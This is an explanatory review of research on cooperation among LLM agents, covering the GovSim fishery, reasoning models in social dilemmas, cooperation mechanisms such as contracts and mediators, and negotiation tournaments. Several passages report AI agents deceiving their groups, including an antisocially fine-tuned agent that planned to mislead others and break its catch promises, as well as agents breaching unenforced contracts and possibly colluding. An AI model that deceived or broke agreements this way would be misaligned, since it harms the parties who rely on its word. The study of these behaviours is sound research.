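Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents share a resource that grows back. In its best-known version they fish in a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The simulation removes the fish. If the agents want more than the lake holds, it hands out the stock at random, ton by ton.
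3. A "mayor" announces what everyone caught, and the agents talk in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons.

A run lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. If five agents each take 10 tons a month from a stock of 100, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each for the whole run.

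If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80 tons. The group then has to cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to bring the lake back to 100. If all five share the cut equally, each gives up 4 tons, which leaves the overfisher 6 tons ahead and each of the others 4 tons behind. Concern for the others would therefore stop an agent from overfishing only if it valued each of their payoffs more than ⅜ as much as its own. A selfish agent may also refrain, because the others could overfish in return.

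In the GovSim prompt, each fisherman's goal is to optimise his own income over many months. GovSim therefore tests whether agents with a selfish goal can manage a common resource, and a group can succeed even if no agent in it has a positive w.

In 2024, most models failed to sustain the resource in GovSim, and many emptied the lake in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in only 53% of runs across GovSim's three versions, which share the same arithmetic but concern a fishery, sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each succeeded in all five runs of the fishery, but in the other two versions combined, GPT-4o succeeded in only three of ten runs and GPT-4-turbo in one of ten. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to keep track of only fish, instead of sheep and grass or widgets and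 pollution.

Poor foresight explains these failures better than greed does. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch without a group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could.

Piatti and colleagues then tried a remedy based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models couldn't work out for themselves, so the improvement may have come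 from that number alone. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same sentence and likewise suggests that agents may fail because they can't predict the long-term effects of their actions.

Some later models no longer need this help in the fishery. In 2024 the best open model, Qwen-110B, sustained the fish stock in two of five runs. In *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), the smaller and newer Qwen3-32B succeeded in all five runs and caught 113 tons per agent out of a sustainable 120. Groups built on OLMo-3.1-32B, another recent open model, still couldn't sustain the stock, though. The follow-up work cited in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) changes the rules instead, adding elected leaders, sanctions and reputation to groups of LLM agents.

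### One bad agent among four good ones

Piatti and colleagues also tested how an established group copes with a greedy newcomer. After three months, they added an agent instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to everyone else's welfare. With GPT-4o, the share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

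In October 2026 Kumar and colleagues reported that they had produced a more severe version of this problem without telling any agent to be greedy. To test whether documents about people change how a model treats them, they started with 1,625 realistic situations in which people use AI assistants. From these they generated four matched sets of about 12,000 documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, which described the same tasks but gave users different motives. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set. The other two sets described users who pursued legitimate personal goals or just wanted to finish a task.

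The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B, each on one set. They also briefly trained every copy, and the original model used for comparison, to use software tools, because fine-tuning had left some copies unable to follow the game's answer format. In the fishery, all the agents had the same prompt and the same goal of maximising their own long-run income.

| Group of five | Runs lasting 12 months | Average length (months) | Average catch per agent (tons) |
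|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 112.6 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 108.6 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 33.8 |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 81.7 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20.2 |

In the first month the antisocial agent took 23 tons on average, while each of the other four took 10. That left about 37 tons, which grew back to 73. The sustainable share was then about 7 tons per agent, so agents that kept to the original 10-ton limit would also be overfishing.

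The average of 33.8 tons includes the antisocial agent's own catch, so its peers averaged less than that. If the four peers caught equal amounts, the group's equality score implies roughly 27 tons for each of them and 60 for the antisocial agent. The antisocial agent caught more than its peers but only about half as much as an agent in the original group, so it did badly at its assigned goal as well as harming the others.

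The agents privately wrote out their reasoning before each catch. In all 15 runs, the antisocial agent planned in the first month to mislead the group, and 82% of its later catches exceeded its latest promise. In one run it took 30 tons, then promised to take 10 but privately settled on 12 because the excess "can be easily explained away". The lake collapsed in the fourth month.

Training may have changed what the agent expected of others rather than given it a negative w. A selfish agent that expects everyone to overfish has good reason to take the fish first. Kumar and colleagues' trust game provides some evidence on this. A model starts with $10 and sends any part of it to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, antisocial models sent a person $0.08. They sent $7.19 when a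 random device with the same record decided how much came back, so their distrust was directed at people.

In a one-way version of the game, the recipient can't give anything back, so the giver's expectations are irrelevant. Prosocial models gave more on average to a user of AI assistants, but the antisocial models' gifts varied considerably between training runs. The evidence that w changed is therefore weaker than the evidence that trust changed.

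Prosocial training also had drawbacks. Prosocial models still sent $4.30 to the person with ten exploitative exchanges on record, and all-prosocial groups managed the lake worse than groups of the original model did. Remaining format errors may partly explain the worse management. The original groups also managed the lake almost as well as possible, so this experiment couldn't show much benefit from prosocial training.

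To check whether the antisocial models were just copying descriptions of badly behaved AI, the researchers trained another copy on texts about misaligned AI systems. When groups included one such agent, 5 of 15 lasted 12 months. That agent hardly ever planned to mislead anyone and almost always described its own catch as cooperative. Training on the antisocial documents still caused every group to collapse after the researchers filtered out descriptions of assistants' behaviour. Real accounts of AI users mix many motives, so ordinary training data should have a weaker effect than these one-sided collections. However, beliefs about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text.

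### Reasoning and free-riding

Kumar and colleagues switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode in the fishery. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this setting can matter a great deal. Both concern reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering. Neither study gave the models a goal in its prompts.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in several one-off games. In the public-goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes takes a net loss of 50 points and gives each of the others 50, so contributing makes sense for an agent with w above ⅓. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up 100 points to give its partner 200, which makes sense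 if w is above ½. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give away.

The table shows results without and then with reasoning, based on 100 trials per model and game.

| Models | Points given away | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47, 30 | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
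| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 49, 28 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41, 32 | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every model family, but by very different amounts. Claude with extended thinking still contributed 93% of the time, so a model can reason at length and remain cooperative. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

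Reasoning did not turn these models into consistent pure optimisers. R1 never cooperated in the other two games, but it gave away an average of 28 of its 100 points in the dictator game, where a pure optimiser would give nothing. No single w between 0 and 1 produces this pattern, because an agent that values its own points more than the other player's would keep all 100. A preference for fairly even splits fits the results better, and it may apply only when the model recognises the task as sharing.

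Developers train reasoning models differently from their counterparts, so the two differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. When they made it write out five or six steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell by about 60%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one trial, its last step was to "ensure self-interest", although nobody had given it that goal.

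In repeated play, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, until their contribution rates were nearly equal. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate ended below 50%. Replicator dynamics would predict this pattern, in which free-riders earn more than the other members of their group but groups with more free-riders earn less.

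*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and joins one of two groups, then decides how much to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally within the group. If all seven join the same group, each token contributed returns 0.23 tokens to the contributor. One group allows sanctions, so a member can spend one token to deduct three from another member or to give another member one.

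| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning versions at the bottom of the table contributed less than the four ordinary models. Llama matched the average of 18.3 from an earlier experiment with people, though people enforced contributions mainly by punishing, while the models preferred to reward. Within o3-mini, however, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run. The high-effort o3-mini agents also earned the least of any model in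 the table, partly because they punished one another. The comparison supports a claim about particular reasoning models better than a general rule that more thinking produces more greed.

The design also favours free-riding. Agents couldn't talk, and the game gave them new identities every round, so nobody could build a reputation or repay a particular partner. An agent that only maximises its own payoff then contributes nothing unless it risks sanctions. o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time. It had not been given a goal, and it justified contributing nothing as a way to maximise its own payoff, which is the goal that game theory textbooks assume.

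A difference in incentives helps to reconcile the two kinds of study. In the fishery, overfishing ruins everyone, including the agent that overfishes, so better reasoning should help a selfish agent hold back. In a one-off public-goods game, better reasoning only makes it clearer to the agent that contributing lowers its own score. Greater capability could therefore raise cooperation in the fishery and lower it in the public-goods game without any change in w.

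All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for today's models. The general pattern still seems right, since *CoopEval*, a newer benchmark of cooperation mechanisms, found that recent models defect in social dilemmas without such a mechanism.

### A war game that rewards peace

In Welfare Diplomacy, Mukobi and colleagues' version of the board game Diplomacy, players still have selfish goals, but each year they score one point for every supply centre they hold, minus one for every military unit.

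Suppose two neighbours each have four centres and four units. While both stay fully armed, neither scores anything. If both disband all their units, each scores 4 points a year. But if one keeps two units for a year and uses them to take a centre from its defenceless neighbour, it gives up 2 points once and gains 1 point every year until the game ends. With ten years left, the attacker comes out well ahead. Permanently keeping two units as a guard would prevent this but would give up half of the 4 points a year.

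This incentive helps to explain why the agents that disarmed together in Mukobi and colleagues' tests were easy to exploit. The new scoring rewarded peace but did not protect peaceful agents from attack, so an agent that considered only the reward would seem to cooperate very well until it met an aggressor.

The Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, addressed part of this problem by placing agents among strangers. It also found that agents performed differently at haggling than at enforcing norms, which suggests that they don't have one general level of cooperativeness that an average score could capture.

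### What toy games can establish

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that further rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will help much in predicting how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games are easy to interpret but leave out most of what matters in practice. More complex games are harder to interpret, because agents may fail to cooperate when they have misunderstood the task. In GovSim (2024), for example, agents had a chat, a memory and a year of decisions, and how well a group did depended largely on its ability to work out a sustainable catch.

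Tilli also objects that models react to wording that should make no strategic difference, and the evidence for this is strong. GPT-4o managed fish far better than sheep or pollution, although the arithmetic was identical. DeepSeek V3 cooperated in 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but never dropped to 5 tokens or less in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. A figure such as GPT-4o's 96% contribution rate therefore describes one model's response to one prompt and can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o would cooperate elsewhere.

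Familiarity with the game and awareness of being tested are harder to rule out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was in a public goods game, the name used in thousands of papers. Li and Shirado told theirs that it was taking part in a study. They tried to limit the use of textbook knowledge by not revealing in the repeated game that there would be further rounds, but a model could easily recognise either experiment.

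Comparisons between two conditions are more reliable than absolute cooperation rates, as long as the model, game and wording stay the same. GPT-4o cooperated less when it had to reason first on an otherwise identical task. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's settings and retold it as a story for Llama and o1-mini, and the difference between the two models largely remained. Kumar and colleagues replaced one agent in groups that otherwise always succeeded, and every group with an antisocial replacement collapsed. OLMo showed a similar trend, although its groups were unstable even without a replacement. Even these comparisons could mislead if reasoning or fine-tuning changes how readily a model recognises a test.

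Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead of scoring whole scenarios. She groups these properties into five clusters: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, handling of social norms, and strategic skill. Researchers would have to find out how each property affects the results of interactions, and then how strongly a given agent has it. They could test a single property, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would benefit the agent, in many different tasks, some of them hard to recognise as tests.

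In the fishery, researchers would measure whether an agent can calculate a sustainable catch, whether it keeps its word, and how much it values the others' income. They would then predict how long a group of such agents should last and run the simulation to check. Piatti and colleagues have already measured foresight separately, and Kumar and colleagues have counted broken promises. But foresight and survival both tend to improve as models become more capable, so the link between them across models doesn't prove that foresight alone made the groups last longer.

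The proposal has weaknesses, which Tilli partly acknowledges. Results could be misleading if the list omits an important property or defines one badly, and an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. Much of the good behaviour of today's models also comes from training for helpfulness, so measuring their altruism may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. A company that trains a trading agent to make a profit, for example, would have to measure it again afterwards.

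## Keeping selfish goals but changing the rules of the game

A company that trains a trading agent to make a profit has little reason to make it considerate of rival traders. Whoever runs the market can instead leave the agent selfish and change the rules so that cooperating earns it more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach and compare four kinds of cooperation mechanism on the same language models. They point out that prompting or fine-tuning agents to be considerate works only if users and developers choose to do it, whereas a good rule also works on wholly selfish agents.

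By one definition, a rule counts as a cooperation mechanism only if players can still make all their original moves and the rule adds no payoff from outside the group. A government subsidy for cooperators would therefore not qualify.

### Four rules applied to the dilemma

One of CoopEval's games is the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

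Under repetition, the same two agents keep playing without knowing which round will be the last. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects for good. If another round follows with probability δ, the agent's expected total is 2/(1 − δ) points if it always cooperates and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) if it always defects. Cooperating is at least as good when δ is ½ or more. At δ = 0.8, the value in CoopEval, the agent gets an expected 10 points by cooperating and 7 by defecting.

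Under reputation, agents change partners every round but can see each new partner's record, so strangers carry out the punishment. A record that lists only an agent's own games can mislead those strangers. Suppose agent A defects against B because B cheated someone earlier. If C sees only that A defected, C may punish A, which gives A a reason not to punish B. If the record also shows what A's partners had done before, C can excuse A's defection against B and still punish defections against partners in good standing.

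Under mediation, agents can hand their move to a third party that follows a published plan. A suitable plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. The table shows the payoff of the agent that picks the row.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

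Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other agent also delegates.

Under a contract, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, propose that a defector pay the other agent 1.5. In the dilemma used here, that gives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
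| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns ½ more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice for a selfish agent. Both agents have reason to sign, because without the contract they would defect and get 1 each.

Several simpler remedies fail. Tewolde and colleagues note that defecting remains the better choice even when agents can talk before they play, when one of them can publicly commit to a move, or when a neutral party can recommend moves to both.

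### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four rules creates an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller record. The equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that no player would gain by changing its plan at any stage, even after someone has broken the agreement, so it can't depend on empty threats.

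The proof uses trigger strategies. All players follow a plan that produces the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all return to the original equilibrium. Nobody gains by refusing to carry out this punishment, because in an equilibrium each player is playing its best response to the others. If the game is likely enough to continue, a defector loses more from the punishment than it gained by defecting.

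With mediation, the mediator itself carries out the punishment. If any player doesn't delegate, the mediator plays the old equilibrium for those who did. Under the contract in the proof, each player that cooperates receives a large sum from every other player. These payments cancel out if everyone cooperates. If the players don't adopt the contract, they all defect.

The theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four rules, because an agent gains nothing by behaving differently if the others always defect and never delegate or sign anything.

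Christoffersen and colleagues proved a stronger result for the narrower case where one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If everyone can observe the whole state of the game and the proposer has enough freedom in setting the terms, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. But the proposer keeps the entire gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. In the dilemma, it could demand cooperation plus a signing fee of 1, leaving it with 3 and its partner with 1. The guarantee fails if several agents can make proposals, because an agent may use one contract to improve its fallback when bargaining over the next.

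The same researchers tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight reinforcement-learning agents in simplified versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, where McKee and colleagues' selfish agents had never learned to clean, the other agents paid a cleaner for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with few other apples nearby had to pay the rest of the group.

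Ordinary training often failed in these games with larger groups, perhaps because an agent can't judge a contract before the group has learned to play under it. The researchers therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then taught them which to propose and accept. The group's total reward at least matched that of a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in two-agent Harvest, where there were enough apples for both. The agents chose only the size of the payment, since the researchers wrote the other terms by hand.

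### Six selfish models, four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In each prompt, they told the model to maximise its own total points and gave the moves neutral names such as A0 and A1.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other, until both charge 2.

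The researchers ran every possible match-up three times under each rule except reputation, where partners had to vary. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning plan. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games. The last column shows the score after simulated selection with replicator dynamics.

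| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, including the two that ran without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that reasoning models are the ones that fail to cooperate. But neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models a goal, whereas these models were told to maximise their own points, so their defection is weak evidence about the w they acquired in training.

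The models' cooperation under the rules is also weak evidence that they would cooperate without them. When GPT-5.2 classified the models' stated reasons, self-interest and equilibrium play were the most common. A model that cooperates because a contract makes it profitable is likely to defect once the contract ends.

The researchers acknowledge that three runs per match-up are too few to show how any particular pair of models interacts, so they rely on averages. Some differences between averages are also small compared with the reported error margins, which are 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation. The data don't firmly establish which of those two works better, but the advantage of contracts over no mechanism is far too large to be due to sampling error.

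The scores behind these averages also varied by game. Repetition scored 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only about 0.35 in the other two. Contracts scored at least 0.71 in all four.

The ranking changed again in a separate check using the stag hunt. Cooperating is each player's best move in this game as long as the other cooperates too, so players need confidence in each other more than they need payments. Full cooperation gives a payoff of 5. The average payoff was 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and about 4.9 or more with either form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen still had trouble under contracts, possibly because the extra rules made the game harder to follow. Choosing a mechanism therefore requires knowing what is preventing cooperation.

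### Why selection now favours cooperation

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o scored −0.13, less than it would have scored if everyone had always defected, because the other models exploited its cooperation. Selection then eliminated it, as it eliminates altruists in the simple model described earlier, and the average score of the remaining population fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised the score to almost exactly 1. Cooperating was now the most profitable choice, so the models that lost ground were mostly those that failed to use the rules well. GPT-4o did badly here as well, but for a different reason. It sometimes recognised that one move was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

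Early success under a rule doesn't always last. In one simulation of the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second most when all six models were equally common, but the second least by the end, after the mix of partners had changed.

Owners who replace low-earning agents would therefore strengthen cooperation in a market with such rules, but destroy it in a market without them. The effect also depends on the initial mix of agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, agents that punish defection out-earn unconditional defectors only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. The simulation began with equal shares of six models, most of which were willing to cooperate under the rules, so a market already full of defectors might not become cooperative.

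The simulation could also choose among only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the rules. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) takes up this problem in a simulated marketplace with several goods. Its experiments add sanctions, governance and judicial mechanisms, and include attackers with optimised prompts.

### When agents misread the rules

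The reputation system with the fuller record produced the lowest score of any mechanism, although in theory it can support full cooperation. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so agents did not benefit from a good record.

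Cooperation was also slow to start. Models other than Gemini defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma. These defections went into the records and gave later partners a reason to retaliate.

The fuller record, which should let agents tell punishment from cheating, scored lower than the simple one, but the difference is within the margin of error. In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the records were shorter. It also tended to work better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle them better.

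Agents might do better with a short judgement of another agent's behaviour than with a long record of it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents that witness an action broadcast their opinion of it, and others can read this gossip before deciding how to treat the agent that acted. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that such gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested LLM agents. It also cites a theoretical result that well-known reputation rules become unstable when each agent has its own incomplete and unreliable information, because agents then disagree about who deserves punishment.

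Models had less trouble with mediators and contracts, partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public-goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, the rate was 83% for Claude and 50–67% for the other models. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts before selection and about the same afterwards.

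Contracts can also redistribute money in ways that hurt a careless signatory. In the public-goods game, groups with contracts averaged 1.44 points per player, close to the 1.5 for full cooperation. But Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's score varied widely between runs, so a few bad contracts may explain its low average. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent's owner could therefore lose money even when contracts make the group better off.

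### Who enforces the contract

Agents in CoopEval can't break a contract, because the program transfers the points automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues also assume that contracts are always enforced, by building the payments into the agents' rewards. Outside such experiments, somebody has to detect a breach and collect the money.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested what agents do when nobody enforces their agreement. A customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. LLM agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes, and they kept doing so when the contracts became easier to fulfil. When prompts told them not to defect or described institutional incentives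 to comply, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less. An owner who gains from breaches may therefore not want to add such a prompt.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to make agreements binding. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares and pay for each step with a chip of the matching colour. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. An agent can promise to pay for one of its partner's later steps and then not pay. In one kind of contract, code makes the promised payment automatically. In another, a separate language model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the step. The researchers found that contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading, though each model played only against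 a copy of itself.

Both kinds of contract work because the program controls the chips. A real-world equivalent would be a payment platform that holds the agents' money or a court that can seize their owners' assets. A mediator needs similar control over the moves of the agents that delegate to it, and those agents have to trust it to follow its published plan.

Repetition and reputation work without an enforcer, but only if agents have lasting identities. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. If a defector can return under a new name, its old partners can't punish it or warn others about it.

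Payments aren't always possible either. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value to its owner, which would be worth less to anyone who received it as compensation. An agent with no money can't pay a penalty.

Enforcement also costs money. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing comparisons largely ignore the financial costs of the mechanisms. In the dilemma used here, mutual cooperation is worth 1 more to each agent than mutual defection. If writing, monitoring and enforcing a contract costs each agent more than 1, they would be better off defecting.

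A mechanism that helps its members can also harm everyone else, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion. For example, agents for rival sellers could use a binding contract to keep prices high. Without one, a price agreement might break down because each seller gains by cheating on it. Market designers therefore have to decide which agreements to enforce as well as how to enforce them.

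### The case for building in concern for others

Agents will sometimes meet only once, under disposable names, with nobody to hold a deposit or settle a dispute. In a prisoner's dilemma under these conditions, two selfish agents defect, while two agents with w above ½ cooperate without any mechanism. The catering study illustrates this less directly. An unenforced instruction not to defect greatly reduced breaches of contract, but the agents received it only because the experimenters chose to include it.

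But selection works against concern for others in exactly these situations. Built-in concern would last only if owners couldn't easily remove it or had reasons to keep it besides the agent's earnings.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) explores a possible way to get agents to cooperate without enforcing an agreement. Each agent sees a single score for how similar its partner is to itself, and such signals can induce cooperation. The agents need a trustworthy source for the score. The idea is related to the earlier result that altruists can survive if they recognise one another.

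Rules and built-in concern can also support each other. Take an agent with w = ⅓, which isn't enough to make it cooperate in the dilemma without help. Switching from defection to cooperation under a contract with a penalty t changes its objective by

−1 + t + w(2 − t)

The agent with w = ⅓ therefore cooperates if the penalty is above ½, while a selfish agent needs a penalty above 1. If the penalty is 1.5 but the enforcer catches only some defectors, the agent with w = ⅓ cooperates if its chance of being caught is above one-third, while the selfish agent needs a chance above two-thirds. When the game is repeated, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation falls from 50% to 20%, provided both agents have this weight and punish defection as before. A modest concern for others could therefore matter most where rules exist but enforcement is unreliable.

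## Negotiation tournaments: friendly agents against tough ones

A tenant who sends an agent to negotiate a rental contract can write a prompt to make it friendly or tough, but usually can't retrain the model or add a mediator or a penalty clause to the talks. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition to find out which prompts work best. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues analysed its 180,098 negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which PNAS published in 2026.

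### One model, hundreds of prompts

The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from beginners to experienced negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so only the prompts differed. Before each prompt, the organisers added an instruction that told the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, this made agents follow the prompts more closely.

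In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. The entrants then saw their agents' results and revised their prompts. The main round had 197 agents, and each negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three cases, once in each role.

In one case, the agents negotiated only the price of a used chair. The seller could sell it to a shop for $40, and the buyer could buy a similar one from a shop for $120, so any price in between left both better off, with $80 to divide. The other two cases, an employment contract and a rental contract, covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by conceding the issues they cared about less. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points in these two cases and got 500 if the talks failed.

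Prizes depended on the agent's own gains, the joint gains, how satisfied the other agent was, and how few messages the negotiation took. Entrants therefore had a reason to make their agents pleasant even if this didn't increase the agents' own gains.

To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing for one's own. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts and mostly agreed with the model. The scores describe an agent's instructions, and its behaviour can differ. For example, an agent called Loser, whose whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored 0 for dominance, but in a sample chair sale it demanded $200 and refused to take less.

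### More deals on worse terms

Agents reached a deal in 68% of chair sales, 69% of employment talks and 63% of rental talks. Almost a third of chair sales wasted the $80 on offer. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information can make some failures unavoidable. But the prompts clearly made a difference too, because individual agents' success rates in the chair sale ranged from 40% to 86% against almost the same opponents.

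The table shows how much more or less agents earned, on average, when their prompts scored 50 points higher on one scale and the same on the other. The "deals only" columns leave out negotiations that ended without a deal.

| Case | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
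| Used chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warmer agents earned more in every case because they reached more deals, though usually on slightly worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms in the chair sale and the employment talks, but earned more overall only in the chair sale.

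Vaccaro and colleagues also conclude that dominance makes talks more likely to fail, but their main results give this little support. An agent's dominance score had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a deal in any of the four cases. When the researchers included both agents' scores, a more dominant counterpart made a deal less likely in the table sale, but not in any of the main-round cases. Agents lost deals mainly by being cold, which a prompt can avoid while still telling the agent to be firm.

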